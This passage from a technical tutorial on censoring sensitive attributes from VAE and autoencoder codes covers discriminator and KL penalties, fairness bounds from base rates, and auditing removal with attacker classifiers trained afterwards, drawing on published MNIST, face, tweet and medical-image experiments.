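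Giving the decoder the attribute helps remove it from z only if z is compressed. *CEPAE* (2026), which is about time series, explains that an autoencoder trained on reconstruction alone can store everything in z, and its decoder can then ignore the extra input. The KL term discourages this only weakly. Averaged over the data, it includes I(x;z), which includes I(a;z), so each nat of information about the attribute in z adds one nat to the loss. Dropping gender from z can therefore lower the KL term by at most 0.693 nats, while a single badly reconstructed pixel can add 2 nats to the loss. A discriminator close to its optimum raises the penalty on each nat about the attribute from 1 to 1 + λ.

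The encoder could also receive the attribute a. In the probability model behind a conditional VAE, the true distribution of codes depends on both x and a, which is a reason to give a to both networks. But then every new photograph needs a gender label before anyone can encode it. If only the decoder gets the label, nobody needs it after training, as Moyer and colleagues point out.

### The MNIST study

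Wang and colleagues compared these choices in 2018 on MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The attribute to remove was the digit class, so the 20-dimensional code should keep only the handwriting style. The encoder, decoder and discriminator each had one hidden layer of 500 units. They trained on 60,000 images for 100 passes, with one discriminator update and one VAE update per batch.

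Digit class is harder than gender to remove without hurting reconstruction, because it determines most of the picture. An ideal decoder would lose at most ln 10, or 2.30 nats, but a decoder that predicts each pixel independently loses far more. A pixel that is inked in half of the candidate images adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss, so four such pixels exceed the ideal decoder's limit.

Before any censoring, the discriminator identified the digit from the code with the accuracies below. Chance is about 10%.

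| Networks that receive the digit class | Accuracy without censoring |
|---|---|
| Neither | 97.1% |
| Decoder only | 84.1% |
| Encoder and decoder | 75.1% |

In theory, predicting a from z should have been at chance for both conditional models, since their probability model makes z and a independent. Wang and colleagues blame the shortfall on imperfect optimisation and the limited range of functions the networks can represent. A conditional decoder therefore achieves little alone, at least with networks this small and a code this large.

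They then tried to remove the rest with either the discriminator, at increasing values of λ, or KL censoring, which multiplies the KL term by a number γ greater than 1, as in a β-VAE. Both could hide the digit almost completely, but the discriminator lowered the ELBO less, and only slightly when the decoder was conditional.

KL censoring gave blurrier images than adversarial censoring, though Wang and colleagues also found them somewhat cleaner. The blur makes sense because the KL penalty applies to all information in the code, while the discriminator adds a penalty only for information about the digit. At γ = 8, the strongest KL setting for which they show images from the conditional models, every nat in the code adds 8 to the loss. At λ = 20, the corresponding discriminator setting, a nat about the digit adds up to 21, while a nat about the slant of the pen still adds 1.

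They encoded a digit and decoded it with a different class label, which should turn a 3 into, say, a 7 in the same handwriting. They also drew codes at random from the prior and decoded them with a chosen label. Censoring with the discriminator made both sets of images look better, especially when only the decoder had the label. This is some evidence that removal can help a conditional decoder, because a code that still contains the class "3" conflicts with the label "7".

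The unconditioned VAE needed much larger weights to reach a similar level of removal (the examples use λ = 50 and 100, and γ = 20 and 50), and its ELBO fell quickly as the weight rose. The images it generated from random codes were severely degraded. Knobbout's decoder had no label either. In his experiment on hiding the digit 8, the alternating method left the "imprint" of an 8 across most of the rebuilt digits, which is what averaging over the possibilities would produce. His own method gave cleaner results and in some cases turned an 8 into a 3 or a 6.

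The removal figures need some caution because Wang and colleagues measured invariance with a discriminator trained in parallel with the VAE, not with a new attacker on frozen codes. In the uncensored runs, this discriminator sent no gradients back to the VAE, but it still had to learn from codes that kept changing, so the accuracies of 97.1%, 84.1% and 75.1% are probably underestimates. In the censored runs, the encoder had trained to defeat this same discriminator, so accuracy near chance may partly mean that the discriminator had not kept up with the encoder's changes. The ELBO comparison does not have this problem, but two methods can only be compared fairly at equal levels of true removal.

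### Fader Networks

Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017), in *Fader Networks*, applied the same combination to photographs of faces. They removed the attribute from the code so that they could edit pictures, for example by adding glasses or making someone look older. They found that if the attribute stayed in the code, the decoder ignored the attribute input and changing the label had no effect.

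Lample and colleagues' model is an autoencoder with no KL term. It compresses a 256 by 256 colour CelebA image from 196,608 numbers to 2,048, and every layer of the decoder receives the attributes. The encoder learns to make the discriminator predict the opposite value of each attribute. Lample and colleagues started λ, the weight on this adversarial term, at 0 and raised it linearly to 0.0001 over the first 500,000 training steps. They call this schedule critical, because without it the discriminator's signal disturbed the encoder too much even at low weights. A small λ made the attribute edits weak, while a large λ made the images blurry even though the decoder received the attributes, because the encoder kept less information about the whole photograph.

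Paid online workers judged whether images looked like real photographs and, separately, whether the changed attribute was visible. They saw the images at 64 by 64 pixels, which hides some blur.

| | Mouth open or closed | Smile | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs judged real | 92.6% | 87.0% | 88.6% |
| Rebuilt with the true attribute, judged real | 88.4% | 75.2% | 78.8% |
| Rebuilt with the attribute swapped, judged real | 79.0% | 31.4% | 45.3% |
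| Swapped attribute recognised as intended | 66.2% | 97.1% | 76.6% |

The comparison model, IcGAN, did much worse. Workers judged at most 23% of its images real, and it rarely changed the mouth or the smile successfully. Lample and colleagues report a root-mean-square reconstruction error of 0.0009 for their model and 0.028 for IcGAN. On their pixel scale, from −1 to 1, 0.0009 is about a ninth of one brightness level, which is hard to believe for a code 96 times smaller than the image. If the 0.0009 is a mean squared error, the typical error is 0.03, or about four levels.

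The drop from 75.2% to 31.4% for smiles suggests that the code still carries information about smiling. If z were independent of smiling, the codes of smiling and unsmiling people would have the same distribution. Decoding an unsmiling person's code with the label "smiling" would then give pictures as natural, on average, as the reconstructions of people who really smile. Assuming that the workers saw equal numbers of smiling and unsmiling people, the 44-point drop means that the two distributions differ by at least 0.44 on the scale of the parity gap. By the relation between gap and accuracy in the previous section, some attacker could then tell smiling from unsmiling codes at least 72% of the time. The same calculation gives 67% for glasses and 55% for the mouth. These numbers are rough, since there were only about 100 images per condition, but the gap for smiles is too large to be noise.

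*StyleAutoEncoder for manipulating image attributes using pre-trained StyleGAN* (2024) notes that conditional VAEs do not ensure that the code is independent of the label, and that Fader Networks have difficulty separating attributes and are harder to train than ordinary generative adversarial networks.

Newer face editors produce much better images. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common score for image quality, compares the statistics of generated and real images as a trained vision network represents them; lower is better. For changes to attributes such as age and gender on CelebA, *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports an FID of 59.4 for a VAE, 27.9 for an earlier model, and 8.2 for its own method, which adapts a text-to-image diffusion model. *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (2025) reports a lower FID and better preservation of identity than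 competing methods when adding or removing glasses. *LatRef-Diff* (2026) edits faces at 256 by 256 pixels and scores them by FID and by whether a classifier detects the intended change.

None of these scores measures whether the code hides the attribute, and many editors need the code to contain it. According to *AttDiff-GAN* (2026), diffusion-based editors typically move a code along a direction that represents an attribute such as youth, which often changes other attributes too because the directions overlap. A code with a direction for youth contains information about age. The gains since 2017 therefore show how good a modern decoder can be, but are little evidence of how much censoring would worsen its reconstructions. Work on codes split into parts is more relevant. *CAD-VAE* (2025) finds that swapping parts between CelebA images changes FID by between 1.07 and 14.65, depending on the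 method.

### Releasing the code or releasing the picture

A company that has removed a sensitive attribute from its codes may want to share reconstructed images instead, because other people's software expects images. Knobbout notes that reconstructed data keep the structure of the original, while the codes do not. But a guarantee about the code z does not automatically apply to the decoder's output.

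When a conditional decoder receives the true label, its output clearly still shows the person's gender, because the decoder restores the attribute that the encoder removed. Better reconstructions match the original photograph more closely, including in gender.

There are two ways to keep the picture from containing more information about the true a than z does. One is to have the decoder compute the picture from z alone, but then the picture will blur. The other is to keep the conditional decoder and give it the same label for everybody, or a label drawn at random without looking at the person. The picture can then be sharp, but it is wrong about many people, and any later use that depends on hair or make-up inherits the error.

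Both ways depend on removing the attribute from the code z. If z still reveals it, the decoded image can too, even when it looks convincingly changed. *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* (2026) reports a similar problem in brain scans, where the attribute is the hospital site that made the scan. Several methods rewrite scans so that they appear to come from one site. Their aim is comparable, though they change the images directly instead of censoring a code. Classifiers trained on the original scans identified the site with a balanced accuracy (the average over sites) of 0.92 before the rewriting and only 0.33 to 0.45 after it. New classifiers trained on the rewritten scans reached 0.87 to 0.91.

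Part of the explanation is that scans from different sites differ in more than brightness and contrast. On the original scans, the outline of the head alone was enough to predict the site with an accuracy of 0.73 to 0.86. A face decoder could fail in the same way if a fixed label made everyone's hair and make-up similar while jaw shape, encoded in z, still differed between men and women.

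## When removal must lower the accuracy of later classifiers

A conditional decoder recovers much of the reconstruction quality lost to censoring because it receives the attribute a directly. If a later classifier takes a alongside z, it can treat the groups differently again, and the parity guarantee no longer applies. A classifier that uses only the censored code may therefore lose accuracy when a helps to predict the label y. The minimum loss depends on the base rates, the share of each group with y = 1.

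### A bound from the base rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, under exact demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

The proof is short. Let p₀ and p₁ be the base rates, e₀ and e₁ the error rates, and q the share of positive predictions, which parity makes the same in both groups. In group 0, the share of positive predictions can differ from the share of positive labels only if some predictions are wrong, and each wrong prediction moves the difference by one person. So e₀ is at least |p₀ − q|, and in the same way e₁ is at least |q − p₁|. Adding the two gives

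e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − q| + |q − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

In this example, the program that accepts photographs for identity cards now handles 100 people in each group. The base rates are 0.7 and 0.3, so group 0 has 70 usable photographs and group 1 has 30. The table gives the fewest errors the program can make if it accepts the same number from each group.

| Accepted from each group | Errors in group 0 | Errors in group 1 | Sum |
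|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 70 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 90 | 20 | 60 | 80 |

The two groups' error rates always add up to at least 40 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 20% or more. Overall accuracy can hide this, as Zhao and Gordon point out. If group 0 made up 90% of all applicants, accepting 70% of each group would give an overall error rate of only 4%, but every error would fall on group 1, where 40% of the decisions would be wrong.

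Approximate parity softens the bound:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − parity gap

This bound connects accuracy to what an attacker can learn. With groups of equal size, if the best attacker is right 60% of the time, the parity gap can be at most 0.20, so the errors in the example must sum to at least 0.20. For the bound to reach zero, the gap must be 0.40, which requires an attacker who is right 70% of the time. A code that allows perfect prediction of y contains y, so an attacker can reach 70% by guessing group 0 when y = 1 and group 1 otherwise.

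Zhao and Gordon also trained classifiers on the Adult dataset, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes. Their discriminator took its input from the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier, not from a VAE's code.

| Weight on the discriminator | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
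| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

The bound accounts for little of the lost accuracy here. With a parity gap of 0.032, it requires the errors to sum to at least 0.165, but they already summed to 0.275 before any censoring, because income is hard to predict from census records. Censoring removed most of the parity gap while adding only 0.02 to the sum. The largest increase in error came from raising the weight from 5 to 50, which barely changed the gap. Always predicting a low income gives an overall error of 0.246, so at weight 50 the classifier had lost half of its advantage over that rule. The bound matters most when y would otherwise be almost perfectly predictable.

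### When attribute and label are unrelated

If y is independent of a, the base rates are equal and the bound is zero. A code can then hide a and still contain all the information about y in the data. In face images, for example, a might be gender and y might be whether the head is turned to the left. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) includes a simulation with an independent target and attribute, in which a representation can be both fair and sufficient for predicting the target.

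Removal can lower accuracy even when base rates are equal. Suppose 30% of each group is smiling, but the camera under-exposes group 1 so badly that nobody can see who is smiling. The best classifier identifies every smile in group 0 and predicts "no" for everyone in group 1, where it is wrong 30% of the time. Its parity gap is 30 points. To reach parity without adding errors in group 0, it has to predict "yes" for a random 30% of group 1, which raises its error rate there to 42%. The bound is still zero because it depends only on how often y = 1 in each group, not on how well the photographs show it.

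### Effective or harmless, but not both

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, studied the question more broadly for medical images, where the aim is the best diagnosis for every group, not equal rates of diagnosis. They divide the features of an image into those that the disease causes (task features) and those that the attribute causes (attribute features). They call data unbiased if the attribute features add nothing to the prediction of y once the task features are known.

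They then define removal as effective if the censored code contains no information about a and ordinary training would have produced a code that contained some. Removal is harmless if, on the test data, the censored code contains as much information about y as the whole image does.

An ordinary classifier uses attribute features only if they help to predict y, so removing them can be effective only if the training data are biased. Removal can be harmless only if the features don't help on the test data, which means the test data must be unbiased. If the training and test data come from the same distribution, removal cannot be both effective and harmless.

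One key assumption is that ordinary training finds exactly the features needed to predict y and ignores the rest. This is an idealisation that supposes unlimited data. Jones and colleagues concede that a model trained on too little data may pick up attribute features that are useless for predicting y, and that removing them could then help, but they doubt that this matters much for today's large models.

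The other assumption is that a code independent of a depends only on task features. The paper derives this from its definitions, but independence alone doesn't imply it. Suppose an attribute feature takes the values 1 and 2 equally often in men, and 3 and 4 equally often in women. A code that records only whether the value is odd depends on an attribute feature but reveals nothing about sex. Without this assumption, only a weaker claim holds, that on the same distribution the best classifier with less information cannot beat the best classifier with more.

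The first assumption does not hold for a VAE, which stores gender because it helps to reconstruct pixels, whether or not it helps to predict anything else. Censoring a VAE can therefore be effective even on unbiased data, and harmless for a label like head direction. The other half of the result still applies, so if gender improves the prediction of y beyond what the task features give, removing it lowers accuracy on data like the training data.

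Jones and colleagues tested their claims on five datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. The sensitive attribute was sex, age, race or skin type, giving eleven pairs of dataset and attribute. For each pair, they compared ordinary training, an adversarial method and a label-conditioned method, using four versions of the training data and five random seeds, for 660 training runs in all. When training and test data came from the same unaltered source, adversarial removal lowered accuracy or left it about the same in both groups, for all eleven pairs.

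### When the test data come from somewhere else

Removal can help if the training data contain a bias that later data do not. Jones and colleagues created this situation by damaging one group's training data and testing on undamaged data. In three separate versions, they took half of the group's sick patients and either blurred their images, dropped them from the data, or relabelled them as healthy.

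Removing the sensitive attribute helped the group whose data was damaged when the images were blurred and the attribute was easy to predict from them. It gave little benefit when the damage was missing patients or wrong labels. When the attribute was hard to predict, removing it made accuracy substantially worse for both groups. The label-conditioned method showed the same trends.

How easily a classifier can predict the attribute varies a lot between datasets. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, measure this by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.64 for sex in one set of retinal photographs, 0.89 for skin type in dermatology images, and 0.99 for sex in one set of chest X-rays.

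Jones and Glocker explain why this matters with a decomposition of the classifier's task:

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x,a) p(a|x), summed over the values of a

If the image reveals the group, the classifier can learn a separate rule for each group, including any flaws in the damaged group's data. If it doesn't, the classifier has to learn a blend, in which the clean group's examples outweigh the bad ones. When 25% of the sick patients in one group were mislabelled, there was no significant loss of accuracy for pairs with an AUC below 0.9. Above 0.9, the damaged group lost more accuracy as the AUC rose. Removal makes the classifier use one rule for everybody, so it can help only when the image reveals the group. This can't be the whole explanation, since removal did little for wrong labels even when the image revealed the group.

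Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments treat the original datasets as unbiased, which is probably false, and that real biases are more complex than a blur filter. They note that anyone with a truly unbiased dataset to test on could train on it instead of removing bias.

A shift in the data also undermines the fairness guarantee. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) shows that any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same answer has a parity gap close to the maximum on some population. One such population is half people from one group whom the classifier accepts and half people from the other group whom it rejects. So a code that hides a among last year's loan applicants may reveal it among this year's. That population is extreme, and a modest shift does limited damage. If no set of codes changes its share within either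 group by more than 5 percentage points, a parity gap that started at zero cannot exceed 10 percentage points.

### Letting the discriminator see the label

One response is to make the code independent of a among people with the same y, instead of fully independent of a. The code may then still reveal a, but only as far as y does. Any classifier that takes only such a code satisfies equalized odds, and a perfect classifier remains possible.

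Suppose the base rates are 0.7 and 0.3, and a classifier has the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f in both groups. It accepts 0.7t + 0.3f of group 0 and 0.3t + 0.7f of group 1, so the parity gap is 0.4 × (t − f). At t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, it accepts 66% and 34%, a gap of 0.32. Even a perfect classifier has a gap of only 0.40. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) prove in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* that the parity gap never exceeds the difference in base rates when both groups have the same true and false positive rates.

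The same formula shows why a code cannot satisfy both targets. A parity gap of zero requires t = f, which is a classifier that accepts usable and unusable photographs equally often. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove this for codes in general, and they give the exchange rate. For yes-or-no decisions, t − f in either group can be at most

(parity gap + equalized odds gap) / difference in base rates

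where the equalized odds gap is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. They trained adversarial and variational encoders on three datasets of income and criminal records, and most of the results fell well short of this limit. A simpler rule, which sets a separate randomised threshold for each group on an ordinary classifier's score, reached it over part of the range. But the rule needs to know each person's group at the time of the decision, and it serves one task only.

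Madras and colleagues target equalized odds by giving the discriminator the label y as well as z. For each value of y, they add the discriminator's accuracy on group 0 to its accuracy on group 1 and subtract 1, then sum the two results. The total is 0 for guessing and 2 for perfect prediction. Because both groups count equally within each label, the discriminator cannot raise its score by always guessing group 0 for usable photographs, even though most of them come from that group.

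The guarantee for equalized odds works like the one for parity. Given any classifier on z, a discriminator can copy the classifier's prediction or reverse it, whichever better predicts the group for each value of y. Its score then equals the gap in false positive rates plus the gap in false negative rates. The best discriminator scores at least as high, so its score is an upper bound on the equalized odds gap of every classifier on z. Using only the score for y = 1 gives a bound on the equal opportunity gap.

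The same change works for the VAE objective, with q(a|z,y) in place of q(a|z). The encoder then lowers a bound on the information that z gives about a beyond what y already gives. If this succeeds, the discriminator does no better than one that is given only y. With base rates of 0.7 and 0.3 and groups of equal size, that means 70% accuracy and a loss of 0.611 nats, compared with 50% and 0.693 nats for a discriminator with no input.

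On Adult, Madras and colleagues found that the discriminator designed for a given fairness measure tended to give the best accuracy when the gap on that measure was small, but results were uneven elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues use two discriminators, one for each value of y, and count errors on y = 1 and y = 0 equally when training the classifier. This cut the difference between the groups' error rates on Adult from about 0.12 to nearly zero, but total error rose because high incomes are rare in the data. On COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants in which the two labels are about equally common, every method lost accuracy as the weight rose, and Zhao and colleagues' method lost the least.

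This approach requires the encoder's designer to know y, which is unavailable when a code is made for unknown later uses. Lechner and colleagues prove a more general limit for two different questions about the same people when at least one question has unequal base rates. No code can allow perfect answers to both questions and also guarantee equalized odds on both for every classifier, except in the trivial case where one question is the other reversed. This is because a malicious user could submit a perfect answer to the first question as an answer to the second.

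Removal can still partly succeed. Madras and colleagues trained an encoder on the records of over 60,000 patients, with age over 70 as the sensitive attribute and a general health index as y. They used the frozen codes to predict ten other outcomes, such as whether a patient had claimed insurance for a particular condition. The equalized odds gap, here the sum of the two error-rate gaps, averaged 0.16 across the ten tasks, against 0.26 for classifiers trained directly on the data, but it was still 0.44 on the worst task.

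### Whether parity is the right aim

The choice between the two targets depends mostly on how far one trusts y. Lechner and colleagues trust it in many settings. They argue that a court convicting every criminal and nobody else should not be called unfair, even though it would violate demographic parity if crime rates differed between groups. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, gives a hiring example in which 30% of the men and 40% of the women are qualified, and a classifier that looks acceptable by parity turns down half of the qualified women. An employer can also easily game parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (2020) cites a concern from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues that parity can make a group look worse and so become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and favors treating parity as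 a long-term goal.

The case for parity is strongest where the labels are unfair. Suppose half of each group is qualified, but past assessors recorded 70% of one group and 30% of the other as qualified. A classifier that is right about everyone then disagrees with the records for at least 20% of each group, and those disagreements count as errors in the base-rate bound. Equalized odds has the same flaw because it also relies on these records. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) accepts that parity can give people decisions they don't deserve, but suggests it may come closer to fairness where historical mistreatment explains the difference in base rates.

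Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, consider a rule that requires parity if and only if the groups differ in their predictive features because of unjust social disparities or measurement errors. They call this the most natural moral extension of earlier work, then offer counterexamples to it. Even where the rule seems right, adversarial removal may not achieve what its supporters want. In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, it did little to correct for wrong labels.

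Parity has the practical advantage that nobody needs y to enforce or check it. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) attributes its adoption in many legal and professional frameworks to this advantage, and recommends examining the base rates before relying on it. When a VAE's later uses are unknown, parity is the only one of these measures that the encoder's designer can target.

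Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that the choice of measure should depend on the setting. In a criminal court, the priority may be that both groups face the same error rates, while for an employer it may be that both groups are hired at the same rate. The identity-card photographs fit neither case well. If group 1 has fewer usable photographs because the camera under-exposes dark skin, the labels are correct and the people are not to blame. Parity would put unusable photographs on some people's cards, and equalized odds would send a larger share of group 1 home without a card. A better camera would bring the base rates together and remove most of the conflict between the two measures.

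## Checking removal with attackers trained afterwards

The guarantees of parity and equalized odds hold only if the trained encoder hides a. The discriminator's final accuracy is poor evidence of this, because the encoder was trained to defeat that one network. The standard test is to freeze the encoder and then train a new classifier, called an attacker, to predict a from the representations.

### Why a discriminator at chance proves little

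If the discriminator has 50% accuracy, the code may hold no information about gender, or the discriminator may be too simple or may not have kept up with changes in the encoder. Its loss gives only a lower bound on I(a;z), so it can't be used to tell these cases apart.

Suppose two coordinates of z are always +1 or −1. Women's codes have the same sign in both coordinates, men's have opposite signs, and the two possible codes are equally common within each group. Neither coordinate alone reveals anything about gender. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the coordinates, reaches its lowest loss with both weights at zero and outputs one half for every code. A network with one hidden layer can learn to compare the signs and predict gender perfectly. Even when logistic regression fails, other linear classifiers can still cause harm. A rule that accepts a code when the two coordinates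 add up to more than 1 accepts half of the women and none of the men.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) discusses this problem for methods that offer linear guardedness, meaning that no linear model can predict the sensitive attribute *a* with lower loss than a constant guess. Neural networks may still recover *a* from such codes, so the paper's tests include nonlinear attackers. In practice, the guarantee also covers only the sample used to fit the method and may fail on new data.

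Even a simple attacker can show that a discriminator has not kept up with the encoder. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, a logistic regression trained afterwards on the censored codes still recovered considerable information about the attributes.

### How to run the test

1. Before training, set aside photographs that neither the encoder nor the discriminator will see. If the dataset has several photographs of each person, split it by person.
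2. Train the encoder, freeze it, and throw the discriminator away.
3. Encode the photographs that were set aside, in the form that users will receive, and divide the codes into training, validation and test parts.
4. Train several attackers of rising strength to predict a, for example logistic regression, a small neural network, a large one, and an ensemble of decision trees.
5. Pick the attacker that does best on the validation part. Report its accuracy on the test part next to the majority-class rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the largest group.
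6. Run the same attackers on codes from an uncensored encoder, to see how much there was to remove.

The best attacker should be reported because parity has to hold for every classifier that someone might build on the code, and an average over weak and strong attackers is weak evidence of that. The separate validation part matters because the best of ten attackers on the test codes may have been lucky. The size of the test part also limits what one can conclude. With 400 test codes and two equal groups, the accuracy of guessing has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so an attacker at 53% may be no better than chance. With 10,000 codes the standard error is half a point, and 53% is clear evidence of a leak that allows a parity gap of 6 points.

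Raw accuracy needs to be compared with the majority-class rate because it can be high even when the attacker has learned nothing about the attribute. In Knobbout's experiment on hiding the digit 8, always guessing "no" was right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy also solves this problem, since the same guess scores 50%. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) uses it to audit codes computed from audio recordings. The attacker tries to predict the speaker's gender from the frozen codes, without access to the audio. The audit repeats each experiment over several random splits of the data to show how much the result depends on the split.

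### Attackers on text and photographs

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran a clean version of the comparison, using an attacker with the same design as the discriminator. They trained an encoder to predict whether the emojis removed from each tweet were positive or negative. The attribute to hide was the tweeter's race, inferred from location and dialect. They balanced the data so that guessing gives 50% accuracy for both labels.

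Without a discriminator, an attacker recovered race from the codes 64.5% of the time. After 50 passes through the data with adversarial training, the discriminator's accuracy was 49.0%, about chance, but an attacker trained afterwards reached 56.0% on the same tweets. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%, enough for a parity gap of 19 points. In three other pairings of task and attribute, the discriminator was also near 50%, and the attackers reached between 57.3% and 63.1%.

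One possible explanation is that the encoder overfitted, removing the attribute from the training tweets but not from new ones. Elazar and Goldberg checked this by training attackers on 90% of the discriminator's own training data and testing them on the other 10%. Accuracy was still between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the encoder had not removed the attribute even from the data it trained on. The tweets whose writers' race the attackers consistently got right contained rarer words than the others. The encoder may have failed on these tweets because rare words receive few updates during training.

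Strengthening the discriminator helped little. For race with the sentiment task, none of the larger networks tested (up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300) improved on the original. Using five discriminators together lowered the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but using two raised it slightly, and with ten the main task did not train. For age, the attacker's accuracy was 60.2% with a 5,000-unit discriminator, compared with 59.4% with no discriminator.

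They also made a version of the data in which race and sentiment were correlated. For that version, they trained and tested the attacker on balanced data, because otherwise it could predict race well just by predicting sentiment. The same precaution is needed when testing codes meant to satisfy equalized odds.

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, compared two kinds of model on photographs. One was an ordinary network censored by a discriminator. The other was a VAE with a penalty on I(a;z) instead, the kind that Moyer and colleagues proposed and tested with their own attackers. The models were trained to predict gender while hiding race on UTKFace, a set of over 23,000 faces, and to predict gender while hiding identity on FaceScrub, which has 74,000 photographs of 500 people. On Places365, a set of scenes, they were trained to predict whether a picture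 was taken indoors while hiding the type of scene.

Some attackers predict a directly from the censored codes, while others first try to undo the censoring. For the second kind, an uncensored network is trained on other labelled photographs. A small network is then trained to turn each censored code into the features that the uncensored network computes for the same photograph, and a second classifier predicts a from the small network's output. The table gives the attackers' accuracy in per cent.

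| Hidden attribute | Majority class | No censoring | Discriminator | Discriminator, code transformed | VAE penalty | VAE penalty, code transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 53.3 | 54.3 |
| Identity | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 40.4 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| Scene type | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 19.7 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

The transformation uses only the censored code, so it cannot add information about the person. Any gain in accuracy comes from information that the direct attack missed. For identity, the attack on the transformed code reached 40.4%, against 33.7% for the direct attack on the uncensored code, so that direct attack was not the strongest possible either. An attacker's accuracy is always a lower limit on the leak. Song and Shmatikov found much more leakage than an earlier evaluation of adversarial censoring, and they attribute the difference to the earlier evaluation's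 use of logistic regression as the attacker.

The VAE did at least as well as the discriminator on all three, but with some loss of accuracy. Its accuracy on gender in UTKFace was 88.2%, compared with 90.2% with the discriminator and 90.4% with no censoring. Increasing the discriminator's weight did not help, and on UTKFace it made race easier to recover. Censoring also cannot remove information about groups missing from the training data. Gender classifiers trained on faces of a single race still let an attacker tell four races apart about 61% of the time, almost as often as a classifier trained on all four.

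These results are old, but the problem persists. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) report in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that existing methods for removing attributes from finished codes remain vulnerable to nonlinear attackers. Their own method removes the attribute gradually, so one can track how much usefulness the code loses in the process. Simai and colleagues also describe adversarial removal as often incomplete.

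### Why networks without noise keep the attribute

The encoder itself may be part of the problem. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) consider an encoder that uses no random noise. If it gives every photograph a different code, a large enough table could match each code to its photograph and read off the gender. Hence I(a;z) = I(a;x), whatever the training objective. They argue that this applies to every layer of a network whose activation function never sends two inputs to the same output, such as tanh.

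The theorem is somewhat too strong as stated, because a layer's weights can merge inputs even if its activation function cannot. For example, a layer that receives gender and brightness outputs brightness alone if its weight for gender is exactly zero. But training rarely produces a weight of exactly zero. If brightness comes in steps of 0.004 and gender, coded as ±1, has a weight of 0.001, then the output to three decimal places still reveals gender, although Cerrato and colleagues concede that an attacker may find this hard to learn.

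Rounding the output to two decimals would destroy most of the information about gender, and so would adding noise. If the layer adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, even an attacker that has the exact brightness can predict gender correctly only about 50.4% of the time. A VAE adds this kind of noise to every code, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Cerrato and colleagues tested the idea with 225,000 model fits and 110,000 fits by AutoML, software that automatically searches for the best classifier type and settings. They tested eight methods on six tables of personal data, with tasks such as predicting income, credit risk or reoffending. For each combination, they made 15 random splits, tuned the method, and retrained it at eleven censoring strengths from 0 to 1. They then trained AutoML to predict a from the training codes and scored it on the held-out codes.

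With strong censoring, AutoML attackers did about as well as chance against the four methods that use noise or coarse rounding, two of which are VAEs. Against the other four, which include the usual discriminator with gradient reversal, they stayed well above chance at many or all censoring strengths. This fits the theory, but the methods also differ in what they penalise, so noise may not be the whole explanation. None of the eight was a VAE with a discriminator.

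On COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants, the method with the discriminator made predictions with a small parity gap, but its codes still revealed race. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that when a and y are correlated, a classifier that predicts y badly will also look fair. A small parity gap on one task therefore doesn't show that a has been removed from the codes, and an attacker is still needed to check.

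### One sample, many samples, or the mean

The noise in a VAE protects people only if the user of the code cannot remove it. Suppose one coordinate has μ = +0.25 for every woman and μ = −0.25 for every man, with σ = 1. This adds only ½ × 0.25² = 0.031 nats to the KL term for each photograph. The best attacker guesses "woman" when the coordinate it receives is positive. Averaging n independent samples of the code for one photograph divides the noise by √n. With 25 samples, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, so each mean is 1.25 standard deviations from zero.

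| What the attacker receives | Standard deviation of the noise | Accuracy | Largest parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample of z | 1 | 60% | 0.20 |
| Average of 25 samples | 0.2 | 89% | 0.79 |
| The mean μ | 0 | 100% | 1 |

The discriminator trains on samples, so its accuracy here is at most 60%, and the encoder gains little by pushing the groups closer together. But an attacker who uses μ as the code can predict gender perfectly. Combining coordinates also helps an attacker. If 25 coordinates each have this small difference and independent noise, an attacker reaches 89% accuracy from one sample, though no single coordinate gives more than 60%.

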